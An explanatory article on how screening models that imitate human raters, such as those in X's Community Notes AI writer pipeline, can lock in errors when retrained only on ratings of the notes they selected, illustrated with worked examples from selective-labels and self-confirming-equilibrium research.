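# Feedback loops when rater-simulating screeners are retrained on ratings of their own selections

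## How a model that imitates raters screens texts for people to rate

A screener is a model that predicts how human raters would judge candidate texts and selects which ones they will rate. Screeners are useful when software can write far more text than people can read. A language model produces a batch of candidates, the screener drops most of them, and human raters judge the rest. The developers can then retrain the screener on the new ratings, but these cover only the texts it selected, so its own choices limit what it can learn.

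The main real-world system of this kind is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree have found it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme opened to AI writers in September 2025. AI writers can only propose notes, and human ratings still determine which ones appear.

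### Why ratings are scarce

Writing a note now takes very little effort, but rating one still takes a person's time. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) uses public data from June 2025, with about 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes by 1.15 million raters, or about 71 ratings per note. But the ratings are concentrated on a minority of notes, because volunteers mostly rate the notes they come across while using the site. A note effectively needs ten ratings to earn the status "Helpful", and Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten. *CommunityNotes* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 90% of notes never become visible to ordinary users.

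AI writers add to the notes waiting to be rated. Before Community Notes opened to AI writers, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that machine-written notes could overwhelm the raters or spread them too thin.

A screener saves ratings by keeping weak drafts from reaching raters. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, checks its drafts with several screening models before submitting any. In June 2026 it produced 52% of all Helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings, which is nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined. Screening doesn't account for all of this difference, because the Community Writer also chooses which posts to write on and withdraws notes whose first ratings are bad.

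### The bridging score

A screener for Community Notes has to predict something more demanding than popularity. The algorithm computes a bridging score, which is high only when raters who usually disagree both approve of a text. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original formula. It predicts the rating r that rater u gives to note n, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful:

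r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

The first term, μ, is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The product f_u f_n captures viewpoint. Here f_u is the rater's position on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, and f_n is the note's lean on the same scale. The product is positive when the two match. The remaining term, i_n, is the bridging score, which measures the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe it as roughly the average of what is left of each rating after the algorithm subtracts the other terms. They also point out that the plus and minus ends of the viewpoint scale are arbitrary and do not stand for named political camps.

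The algorithm picks the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor. This fivefold difference makes the algorithm favor shared viewpoint over the note's own merit as an explanation for approval. A note with i_n of at least 0.40 is labeled Helpful, one at −0.08 or below is labeled Not Helpful, and any note in between needs more ratings.

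Four raters are enough to show the effect, though the real system requires more. In this example, μ is 0.5, every rater has zero leniency, and f_u is +1 for raters on side A and −1 for raters on side B. With two raters from each side, the viewpoint terms cancel when calculating i_n, so the score is the sum of (rating − 0.5) over the four raters, divided by 4.15 (four raters plus the penalty of 0.15).

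| Ratings | Share approving | Lean f_n | Score i_n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A and two B approve | 100% | 0 | 0.48 | Helpful |
| Two A and one B approve, one B rejects | 75% | 0.25 | 0.24 | Needs more ratings |
| Two A approve, two B reject | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Needs more ratings |
| Four A approve, no B rates | 100% | 0.41 | 0.08 | Needs more ratings |

A simple vote count would treat the top and bottom rows alike. In the bottom row, all four ratings are half a point above the general tendency, and the algorithm can attribute that surplus to the note's helpfulness (i_n) or to its lean. Both have the same effect on the prediction for side A, so the penalties determine the split, and five-sixths of the surplus goes to the lean. A thousand more approvals from side A would leave i_n at 0.083.

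Setting μ = 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports that the algorithm finds μ = 0.17 in the full data. With that value, the evenly split note would score 0.32 and the note with only A raters would score 0.14, both still below 0.40.

Goyal and colleagues describe a gap in this protection. The algorithm treats a rater with little history as neutral, with f_u near zero, so viewpoint explains none of that rater's approval, and all of it counts towards i_n.

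### A simulated jury

Supernotes, a research system that Soham De and colleagues built, shows how a model can estimate such a score before anyone has rated the text. It merges the notes that volunteers have proposed on a post into a single note that more people might accept. One example starts with three notes on a post about medical debt, all still waiting for ratings.

In Supernotes, a language model writes 100 candidate notes for each post. Testing them with human raters, at ten ratings per note, would take a thousand ratings per post. Supernotes uses a jury of simulated raters instead. A simulated rater is a model's prediction of how one person, or a person of one viewpoint, would rate a text. De and colleagues trained the jury's model on 2.1 million past Community Notes ratings. It estimates the probability of each possible rating by each juror for each candidate note.

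The system draws each juror's rating at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, rather than taking the most likely rating. If each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of finding a note helpful, taking the most likely rating would give 100 approvals. Drawing at random gives about 60 approvals and 40 rejections, in line with the predicted probabilities. The system then combines the jury's ratings into one score per candidate note and keeps the note with the highest score.

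Other simulations also lose disagreement between raters. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), language models that answered poll questions as separate individuals repeatedly gave the most probable answer, often with little or no variation. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) used a light model and turned off its step-by-step reasoning, because reasoning tends to collapse the spread of answers across simulated raters.

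Designs also differ in how they obtain a rating. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), each simulated lawmaker writes a one-sentence verdict on a proposed compromise. A second model then converts the verdict to a score from 1 to 5 by measuring how close its meaning is to reference points on a scale of agreement.

The Supernotes model reached an AUC of 0.85. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its precision at picking the best note was 0.7, so roughly three in ten of its top choices were not the best. In a test with human participants, people preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. That is a strong result for the notes the jury picked, but it does not show how people would have rated the 99 candidates per post that the jury rejected, some of which they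 might have liked better.

Models have scored higher on easier material. Xing and colleagues trained models to predict whether a note ends up Helpful or Not Helpful, and the best scored about 0.92 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. But they had first removed every note without a verdict, and 64% of the remaining posts had only helpful notes. A screener in use has to score every draft, including the many on which raters would never reach a verdict.

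### How well models imitate partisan raters

A bridging score depends on disagreement, so a jury needs to match how far apart the two sides are and how much people vary within each. Survey researchers have tested language models on both, and most of the recent results are poor. The tests usually give the model a person's age, race, education and politics and ask it to answer as that person.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated and real respondents on three US surveys. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, while the spread of answers within a party was only 0.41 to 0.91 times the human spread. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. A recent commercial model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme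 on every measure, though they ran it on only one of the surveys.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four models with a simple baseline, a table of the answers that real people with the same demographics most often give. On US attitudes, the models at best matched the baseline's accuracy. On a survey of values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. The models also greatly exaggerated the role of politics. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

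*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) reports the experiment closest to note screening. A model softened the emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal outlet, and 176 Republicans saw original and softened versions. The softening did not affect their trust in the headlines, but simulated Republicans with matching profiles, run on six models, responded clearly to it. This mismatch is worrying because a screener has to make the same kind of choice between wordings. Real conservatives did respond favorably to a deeper reframing, and the simulations mostly predicted the direction of that effect correctly, though three of the six models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

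These errors can raise or lower a bridging score. Suppose that 95% of side A and 60% of side B would approve of a note, and a model stretches this 35-point gap 1.8 times, to 63 points. Side A's approval can barely rise, so most of the change comes from side B, and the result might be 98% against 35%. Average approval falls from 78% to about 67%. In a large, evenly divided jury, i_n would drop by about 0.11, enough to make a borderline note fail. Too little variety within a group can raise the score instead. If the model gives everyone on side B the majority's answer, that side's approval goes from 60% to 100%, and the note looks far more unifying than it is.

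Adding randomness is a poor way to make simulated people more varied. Bang and colleagues tried several common methods, such as raising the sampling temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) or adding life stories. On one model, the simulated people's consistency when asked the same question again fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Real people differ from one another but mostly stick to their answers. Giving each simulated person lasting traits, including disagreements with their party on particular issues, worked better, although the errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people.

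A screener mainly has to rank candidates, and there is some evidence that models can do this. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents ranked 22 new questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but their answers varied too little. After further training on an earlier wave of the survey, the model could better identify which questions divide people most, but it still understated how much people disagree. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* found that asking a model directly for a group's spread of answers generally worked better than simulating its members one at a time, although the direct method overstated how much members of a group differ.

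None of these surveys used fact-checking notes, and a model trained on millions of real ratings, like the one in Supernotes, has much more information than a short demographic profile provides. The errors in screening notes are probably not exactly the same size as those in the surveys. They seem more likely to be in the same direction, at least when the screener asks a general language model to play a partisan, and a developer could check the direction by comparing simulated and human ratings.

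### From one training run to a loop

Supernotes used its jury to choose notes for an experiment. In a running service the process continues:

1. Generate: a language model writes many candidate texts.
2. Screen: the screener predicts how people would rate each one and passes those with the best predicted scores.
3. Rate: people rate the texts that passed.
4. Retrain: the developers fit the screener again, with the new ratings in its training data.
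5. Repeat: the retrained screener chooses from the next batch.

A round is one cycle of screening, rating and retraining. Li and colleagues proposed a similar loop for Community Notes. In their plan, a model predicts how diverse types of users would rate a note and uses those predictions to compute the note's helpfulness score, i_n. They would then train the writing model to raise that score and keep improving it with new human ratings.

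Unlike a screener retrained on ratings of its own selections, the Supernotes model had no influence on its training data, because it learned from ratings of notes that people had written and other people had come across. Those data still had gaps. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that contributors tend to rate notes from the opposing political side. But if the model undervalued some type of note, people kept writing and rating notes of that type, so anyone could check the model against their ratings.

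A screener that learns from its own selections loses that check. If it wrongly predicts that side B dislikes notes that begin by conceding part of a post's claim, it rejects such drafts at step 2, nobody rates them at step 3, and the new data at step 4 contain nothing that contradicts the prediction. Statisticians call such data selective labels, because the outcome is known only for the items that an earlier decision let through. The older ratings of human-written notes still help while the developers keep them in the training set, but their share shrinks with every round. If people can also submit notes without passing the screener, the new data will still include some contrary evidence.

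## The loop in X's Community Notes

The models that screen the Community Writer's drafts were trained on earlier ratings, and one was trained only on ratings of the Community Writer's own notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe each component as it ran from June 2 to 29, 2026, when they paused code and model updates to measure a stable system. Their figures measure how heavily the Community Writer filters, but not whether its choices change from one retraining to the next.

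The Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in that period and 52% of the Helpful ones. These figures exclude Collaborative Notes, a feature in which contributors refine a machine-written draft (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

AI writers reached this share quickly. In November 2025, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) counted eight AI accounts that wrote 5 to 10% of the visible notes each day. In May 2026, the news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of visible notes. X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published AI notes, though Indicator had assumed the operators were hobbyists and researchers. In *Briefing*, written with Alexios Mantzarlis and Craig Silverman, DiResta (2026) reported that six Community Writer accounts wrote over 90% of AI notes in September, and 55% of all Helpful notes.

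### Admission and quota

Developers outside X can also run AI writers through the AI Note Writer API, which lets software fetch posts and submit notes. A new writer first submits 50 test notes, which volunteers don't rate. At least 95% of these must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse.

The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings. It predicts whether people will find a note helpful, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 15 of the 50 test notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes that became Helpful, and no more than 15 may score below the 5th percentile.

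Of the 65 accounts that began this test, 32 published notes for rating. Five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the rest either never submitted 50 notes or passed and then published nothing. The test is itself a screener, because a model's prediction decides whether people can rate a writer's notes. If ClaimOpinion undervalued one of the five accounts that failed, there would be no human ratings to reveal the error.

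An admitted writer gets a daily quota, which depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + needs more ratings)

X calculates a writer's hit rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that writers don't lose quota for covering posts that few people see. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer also can't submit more than five times its recent daily average, and its quota falls to two notes a day if eight of its last ten verdicts were Not Helpful.

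The quota rises steeply near the top. A writer with 100 counted notes, of which 25 are Helpful and 5 are Not Helpful, has a hit rate of 20% and can submit 500 notes a day. If five of the Helpful notes had stayed without a verdict, the hit rate would be 15% and the quota 200. A writer that submits doubtful notes just to learn how people would rate them therefore risks a much lower quota.

Notes written by people score much lower on this measure. Among those with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit only about five notes a day.

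### Choosing posts

Suppose an old flood photo is spreading on X as a picture of this week's weather, and a user asks Grok, X's chatbot, whether it is real. The question can put the post into XXL, the largest of four feeds the API offers AI writers, with about 24,000 posts a day. If users then formally request a note, the post moves into smaller feeds, the smallest of which has about 430 posts a day. Only writers with a good record can use the larger feeds. XXL requires at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the past 90 days.

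The Community Writer first applies its Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will receive a Helpful note. The model uses the post's content, age and engagement, and its author's history. X trains it on posts from the same feeds, each labeled by whether any writer's note on it became Helpful.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, gives a good reason to filter posts. It found that "note not needed" was the most common complaint about AI notes. Raters gave it in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings.

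But the model predicts whether raters will agree, not whether a post is misleading. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes claims that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement disputed the claims, and people and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed the rating process. In the training data, a post like that looks the same as one that needed no note. So does a misleading post that too few people saw to produce ten ratings.

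The Community Writer's earlier choices partly shape these labels, because a post also counts as having no Helpful note if nobody wrote one. Among the posts with Helpful notes in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers. So for the kinds of posts that people rarely cover, the label depends largely on whether the Community Writer wrote a note. Its choices can also affect the model's inputs, because X builds some of those inputs from the Community Writer's past submissions and their outcomes.

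### Writing and screening the drafts

If the flood post passes, two language models research it. CN Grok is a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, including what people found helpful. Grok 4.20 has no such training and follows a detailed prompt instead. Each model can write up to three candidate notes or decline to write any.

CN Grok is trained on past ratings, much as Li and colleagues proposed, so those ratings also influence how notes are written. Miller and colleagues describe the training only in general terms, so it's unclear how much of the training data came from the Community Writer's own notes.

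ClaimOpinion then picks the best candidate from each model. X trained it to predict notes' final statuses and the tags that raters attach to explain their ratings. The training code is public, but the paper doesn't give the dates of the notes in the training data. If all the notes are from before September 2025, no AI writer working through the API influenced them. If X has updated the data since, it probably includes many notes that the Community Writer chose to submit.

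The chosen drafts go to the rejectors, a set of models that can each block a note. The Helpfulness Rejector is the closest to a screener in the sense used here. It is another version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data, and it predicts whether a given note on a given post will become Helpful. The Community Writer runs it five times per draft and sets a lower threshold for posts on which more users have requested a note. As with CN Grok, the paper doesn't report what share of the training data consists of the Community Writer's own notes.

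Another rejector checks the sources cited in notes on posts with images or video. A note that says the flood photo is old must link to a page that shows exactly the same photo. This check mainly tests evidence, so it depends less on past ratings than the other checks do.

### From deletion back to rejection

Once raters can see the note, the Deletion Model predicts from the first ratings whether it will become Helpful. The model uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on the number of favorable and unfavorable ratings from the two ends and the middle of the viewpoint scale. X trained it on the early ratings of past notes, sampled at up to ten points within each note's first 30 ratings. The paper doesn't say who wrote those notes. The model makes its first prediction when a note has three ratings and updates it every minute. Deleting a note with only three or four ratings requires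 an especially confident prediction.

Deleting a note early saves raters' time, although the note still counts against the quota. Early deletion also prevents further ratings, so if the first few raters were unusually hostile, nobody will find out whether later ones would have changed the outcome.

Deleted notes then affect what the Community Writer submits next through the Recent Context Rejector, a language model that predicts whether a draft repeats a recent mistake. Its prompt contains the post, the draft, the Community Writer's 100 latest Helpful notes, and the Community Writer's 100 latest notes that raters found Not Helpful or that it deleted because of their ratings. Public data on notes' statuses arrive 48 hours late, so X uses the Community Writer's own notes to keep the examples current. Every example is therefore a note that the Community Writer chose to submit, which makes this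 the tightest loop in the system.

A mistake could pass through this loop in less than a day. Suppose the Community Writer submits a note that concedes part of a post's claim, and the first raters happen to dislike it. The Deletion Model removes the note, which then becomes an example of failure in the Recent Context Rejector's prompt. The rejector may now block similar drafts, including some that most raters would have liked. Miller and colleagues don't report any case of this, and the prompt includes an instruction meant to prevent it, which is to reject only drafts that match a specific, identifiable pattern in the failures.

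The rejector's short memory should also help. In June the Community Writer earned about 130 Helpful notes a day, so 100 examples cover only about 18 hours. It submitted about 1,400 notes a day, and if one in ten failed, the list of failures would turn over about as fast. Once the rejector blocks every draft of some kind, that kind produces no new failures. The old examples then drop off the list, leaving none that would lead the rejector to block the next such draft. A mistake in this rejector should therefore fade unless new failures keep renewing it. Mistakes that CN Grok or the Helpfulness Rejector learned in training would last at least until X retrains the model.

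### How much the screening removes

The table tracks posts from each feed through the Community Writer in June. Figures in the "Note submitted" column are percentages of the posts that had a draft.

| Feed | Posts | Passed the post filter | Posts with a draft | Note submitted | Note became Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 100% | 6,938 | 1,969 (28.4%) | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 86.4% | 41,922 | 12,496 (29.8%) | 988 |
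| XL | 181,702 | 54.4% | 69,857 | 14,124 (20.2%) | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 17.1% | 76,787 | 8,981 (11.7%) | 946 |

The screening is strictest on XXL, where users have given the least sign that a post needs a note, and only 11.7% of the posts with a draft led to a submission. Including second attempts and revisions, the Community Writer produced drafts about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000 notes, of which about 3,600 earned Helpful status. In five cases out of six, no volunteer saw what it had written. The number of unrated texts is higher still, because each case could involve up to six candidates.

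Human notes give some idea of what the post filter misses. The XXL feed contained 73.4% of all posts on which a human note became Helpful. After the Notable Post Model filtered the feed, it contained 55.8% of them. So the model dropped about a quarter of the feed's posts that had Helpful human notes. Some of that loss may be worthwhile, since the filter also removed more than 80% of the feed. But X can measure the loss only because people wrote notes on posts that the model had rejected. The rejectors that judge drafts have no equivalent check, because nobody else submits the drafts they block.

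### Evidence from outside the loop

Human writers are the most important source of outside evidence. They can write on any post, they don't have to pass ClaimOpinion or the rejectors, and their notes get ratings from the same volunteers. In June, 30% of the posts with Helpful notes had no AI note. The Notable Post Model's labels count notes from any writer, so it can learn from people's successes on posts that the Community Writer avoided. Miller and colleagues left out the Community Writer's notes when they tested this model, so that it couldn't score well just by predicting the Community Writer's choices.

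Other AI writers add less. They wrote under a tenth of AI notes in September, and they had all passed the same ClaimOpinion test.

The outside evidence may also be shrinking. Miller and colleagues found that the number of Helpful notes per day on X rose 86% between late summer 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. If the Community Writer produced 55% of the September notes, everyone else produced about 16% fewer Helpful notes than people alone had a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks. R Street found that the number of notes people wrote stayed fairly stable up to March 2026, so any decline may be more recent, or may mean that fewer of their notes become Helpful.

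Earlier notes also have an advantage that has little to do with their quality. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings judged the AI notes more favorably on average, yet only 13% of the AI notes became Helpful, against 18% of the human ones. Where a post had both, the human note usually came first, and human notes collected a median of 51 ratings against 22 for AI notes. The bridging algorithm's penalty on large values holds down the scores of notes with few ratings, which put the later notes at a disadvantage.

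The Community Writer now often proposes a note first. It did so on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one, not counting deleted notes. Li and Bakker's result suggests that this could make the other writers' notes look worse than they are. Models trained on final statuses would then learn from outside evidence that the Community Writer's speed had already distorted. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

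The Community Writer has one random element too. When drafts from both CN Grok and Grok 4.20 pass every rejector, it submits the CN Grok note. On a random 10% of posts, it may also submit the Grok 4.20 note. This gives X ratings of some notes it would otherwise have held back, and the random choice of posts allows a fair comparison between the two writing models. But both drafts have passed the rejectors, so these ratings can't show whether the rejectors block good notes.

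### What the paper leaves out

Nobody has shown that the Community Writer's standards are drifting, and the paper omits facts that an outsider would need to check. It doesn't report how often X retrains each model, whether new training data replace the old or add to them, or what share of the data comes from the Community Writer's own notes. If X rarely retrains the Helpfulness Rejector, and does so mostly on human notes, the loop through that model is weak. The loop would be much stronger if X retrained it monthly on recent notes, because the Community Writer now produces most of the Helpful notes.

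The quality of the rejected drafts is also unknown. Miller and colleagues report accuracy for the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model separately, but they evaluate the rejectors only as part of the whole system. They don't say how many drafts each rejector blocked, or how volunteers would have rated a sample of them. The Community Writer's high yield of Helpful notes per rating doesn't show whether the rejected drafts were bad, since it would be just as high if many of them were good.

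## Rejected items: errors that new ratings cannot reveal

Retraining can't correct a screener's mistakes about the notes it blocks, because nobody rates those notes. But when the screener passes a note that people dislike, their ratings expose the mistake, and the next retraining can correct it. Over many rounds, retraining lowers predictions that were too high but leaves many that were too low unchanged.

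### An example with two kinds of note

Suppose each batch contains 500 "correction" notes, which say that a post is false, and 500 "context" notes, which add information the post left out. People would approve 30% of the corrections and 40% of the context notes. The screener initially predicts 35% approval for corrections and 20% for context notes, and it passes any kind with predicted approval above 25%.

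In the first round, people rate the 500 corrections and approve about 150. After retraining, the screener correctly predicts a 30% approval rate for corrections. It has no ratings of context notes, so its prediction for them stays at 20%. In the second round and every later one, the corrections pass, the context notes fail, and people approve about 30% of what they see.

A developer who compared the predictions with the ratings would find an approval rate of 30% in both. But if people had used the same 500 ratings on context notes, they would have approved about 200 notes instead of 150 corrections.

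If the prediction for context notes starts 20 points too high, at 60%, instead of 20 points too low, both kinds of note pass. People approve about 200 of the 500 context notes, and one round of retraining corrects the prediction to 40%.

| Starting prediction for context notes | Context notes rated in round 1 | Prediction after round 1 | Prediction after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
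| 24% | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 26% | 500 | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 500 | 40% | 40% |

Whether the initial estimate is above or below the threshold matters much more than the size of its error. An estimate that starts at 24% never improves, while one that starts at 26%, which is only slightly better, is correct after one round.

### Self-confirming criteria

The screener in this example has a self-confirming criterion, a screening rule that matches the ratings of the items it selects but is wrong about some items that people never rate because it rejects them. Let p be the predicted approval for a kind of note, q the true approval and τ the threshold. The criterion is self-confirming if p = q for every kind with p above τ, while at least one kind has p at or below τ and q above it. Any prediction for context notes between 0 and 25% meets this definition, so the loop can settle on many different wrong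 predictions. The correct predictions, 30% and 40%, are also stable, but the loop only reaches them if the predicted approval for context notes starts above the threshold.

The name comes from game theory. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium in which each player makes the best response to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong. For example, a shopkeeper may keep prices high because she expects a rival to answer any cut with a price war. If the rival would do nothing, she won't find out, because she never cuts her prices. Screening is simpler because the raters in the example have fixed tastes and aren't playing against anyone.

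### The hot-stove effect

Bad luck in a small trial can give even a well-designed screener a starting prediction that is too low. Suppose the developers test ten context notes and use the share approved as the starting prediction. If the true approval rate is 40%, there is about a one in six chance that people approve two or fewer, which puts the prediction at 20% or below. There is about the same chance that they approve six or more, which puts it at 60% or above. The trial is unbiased, but only the lucky results lead to more ratings. If many developers did this, their predictions would average about 36% after the next round, because the unlucky ones would still be using the results from their first ten notes.

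Learning researchers call this the hot-stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa) traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do so again, even when the stove is cold. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that any process that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias but keeps bad options in use for longer.

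The bias doesn't require a complete block. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who takes k samples of something with a true average of zero, then h more if the first average is positive and only l more if it is negative. When the learner averages all the samples, the expected result is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the spread of a single sample. With σ = 1, k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, this comes to −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. A good start of +1 gets diluted by ten further samples and shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while a bad start of −1 gets diluted by only one and shrinks to −0.67. If the learner takes no more samples after a bad start (l = 0), as with a strict threshold, the formula gives −0.235.

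Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, which takes sample size into account, removes only part of this bias. Denrell shows that learners who do so are right on average, but most of them still end up with estimates that are too low. The bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling every option.

People often keep sampling. In an experiment in *The road not taken*, participants formed a false impression early and could then choose freely what to try. Their choices became more even over time, and by the end neither group's estimates differed significantly from the true value of zero. A screener with a fixed threshold does not explore in this way, so its errors should last longer than people's.

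### The same problem in courts, clinics and police patrols

The term "selective labels" comes from research on bail. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, wanted to compare algorithms with judges. Judges' decisions determine the data, because only defendants who go free can fail to return to court. Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, "verification bias". According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes described in 1983 how estimates of diagnostic accuracy can be wrong for other patients if doctors give the definitive test only to selected ones.

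*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that a judge deciding bail may use information that the model doesn't have, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their files look the same. Screening avoids this problem because selection depends only on a score that the developers can compute themselves. But judges disagree with one another, so some will release a defendant whom others would detain, and a model can learn from those cases. A screener with one fixed threshold rejects every note that scores below it, which leaves no comparable cases to learn from.

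Developers can make the problem worse by labelling rejected items as failures in the training data. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, describe this in fraud detection. A bank that blocks a new account can't find out whether the applicant was a fraudster, yet it adds the case to the training data as fraud. If the developers in the two-kinds example counted every unrated context note as disapproved, one retraining would take the prediction from 20% to zero. The Community Writer's post filter has a mild form of this problem, because its training data count a post as a failure if nobody wrote a note on it.

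*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a loop in which the records police produce affect where they go next. The model has one officer, two areas and an urn that holds balls of two colors, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that color, which makes future visits to that area more likely.

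When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random rather than even. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with 11% eventually gets all the patrols.

The urn exaggerates a small difference, but it picks the area with more crime whatever the starting mix, because every area keeps some chance of a visit. A threshold removes that chance, so the screener in the example can settle permanently on the worse kind of note.

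Ensign and colleagues also add crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the officer goes. This weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. In their formula, if reports carry a tenth of the weight, the area with 10% crime gets about 38% of the patrols instead of its fair share of 48%. If reports carry half the weight, it gets 46%. On Community Notes, the closest equivalent to residents' reports is the notes that people write and submit themselves. Their benefit probably depends similarly on their weight in the training data, though the numbers for a screener would differ.

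### How far wrong retraining can go

In the two-kinds example, the prediction for context notes is stuck but doesn't get worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining can make predictions much worse. After a single retraining, a model retrained only on the outcomes of accepted cases can be as far from one retrained on everyone's outcomes as the range of allowed models permits (Proposition 3.1).

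The proof is a small example, adapted here to notes. Each note has one feature x, which is 1 for corrections and −1 for context notes. Corrections make up 10% of the batch and context notes 90%, and people would approve every note. The model has a single parameter θ, which can take any value from 0 to some limit B. It predicts that people will approve a note with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and passes the note if that probability is at least 50%, which is the same as θx ≥ 0.

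The predictions for corrections and context notes use the same parameter, θ, with opposite signs, so they always add up to 100%. Raising θ raises the prediction for corrections and lowers the one for context notes.

Training picks the θ with the lowest average log loss, which penalizes the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. If people rated every note, the loss would be

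0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^−θ).

Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1, which is always positive because σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every allowed θ. The best choice is therefore θ = 0. That model passes every note, although its prediction of 50% for each one is poor.

Suppose the developers deploy a model with θ slightly above 0. Context notes get a score of −θ, just below the threshold, so people see only corrections and approve all of them. On these ratings the loss is log(1 + e^−θ), which keeps falling as θ rises. Retraining therefore raises θ to B, the maximum allowed, whereas training on full ratings gives 0, the minimum.

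With B = 5, for instance, the retrained model predicts 99.3% approval for corrections and 0.7% for context notes. Its average loss is 0.007 on the notes people rate but about 4.5 on the whole batch, compared with 0.69 for the model that passes everything. Starting at θ = 0.01, where the model predicts 49.75% approval for context notes, is enough to produce this result in one step.

In this example, the notes and the raters' tastes are the same whichever model is in use, so selection alone causes the failure. The proof shows only that such a failure is possible. It relies on a very rigid model, in which each approval of a correction counts against context notes. If the model had a separate parameter for each kind of note, the outcome would be the milder one in the two-kinds example.

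Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a lending simulation. In each of 400 rounds, a model scored 100,000 applicants and accepted those with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 50%. Credit scores then shifted in response to the model. For comparison, they ran a version that included every applicant's outcome and took its final state as the stable point. A model at the stable point doesn't change when retrained, because it already fits the data its own use produces.

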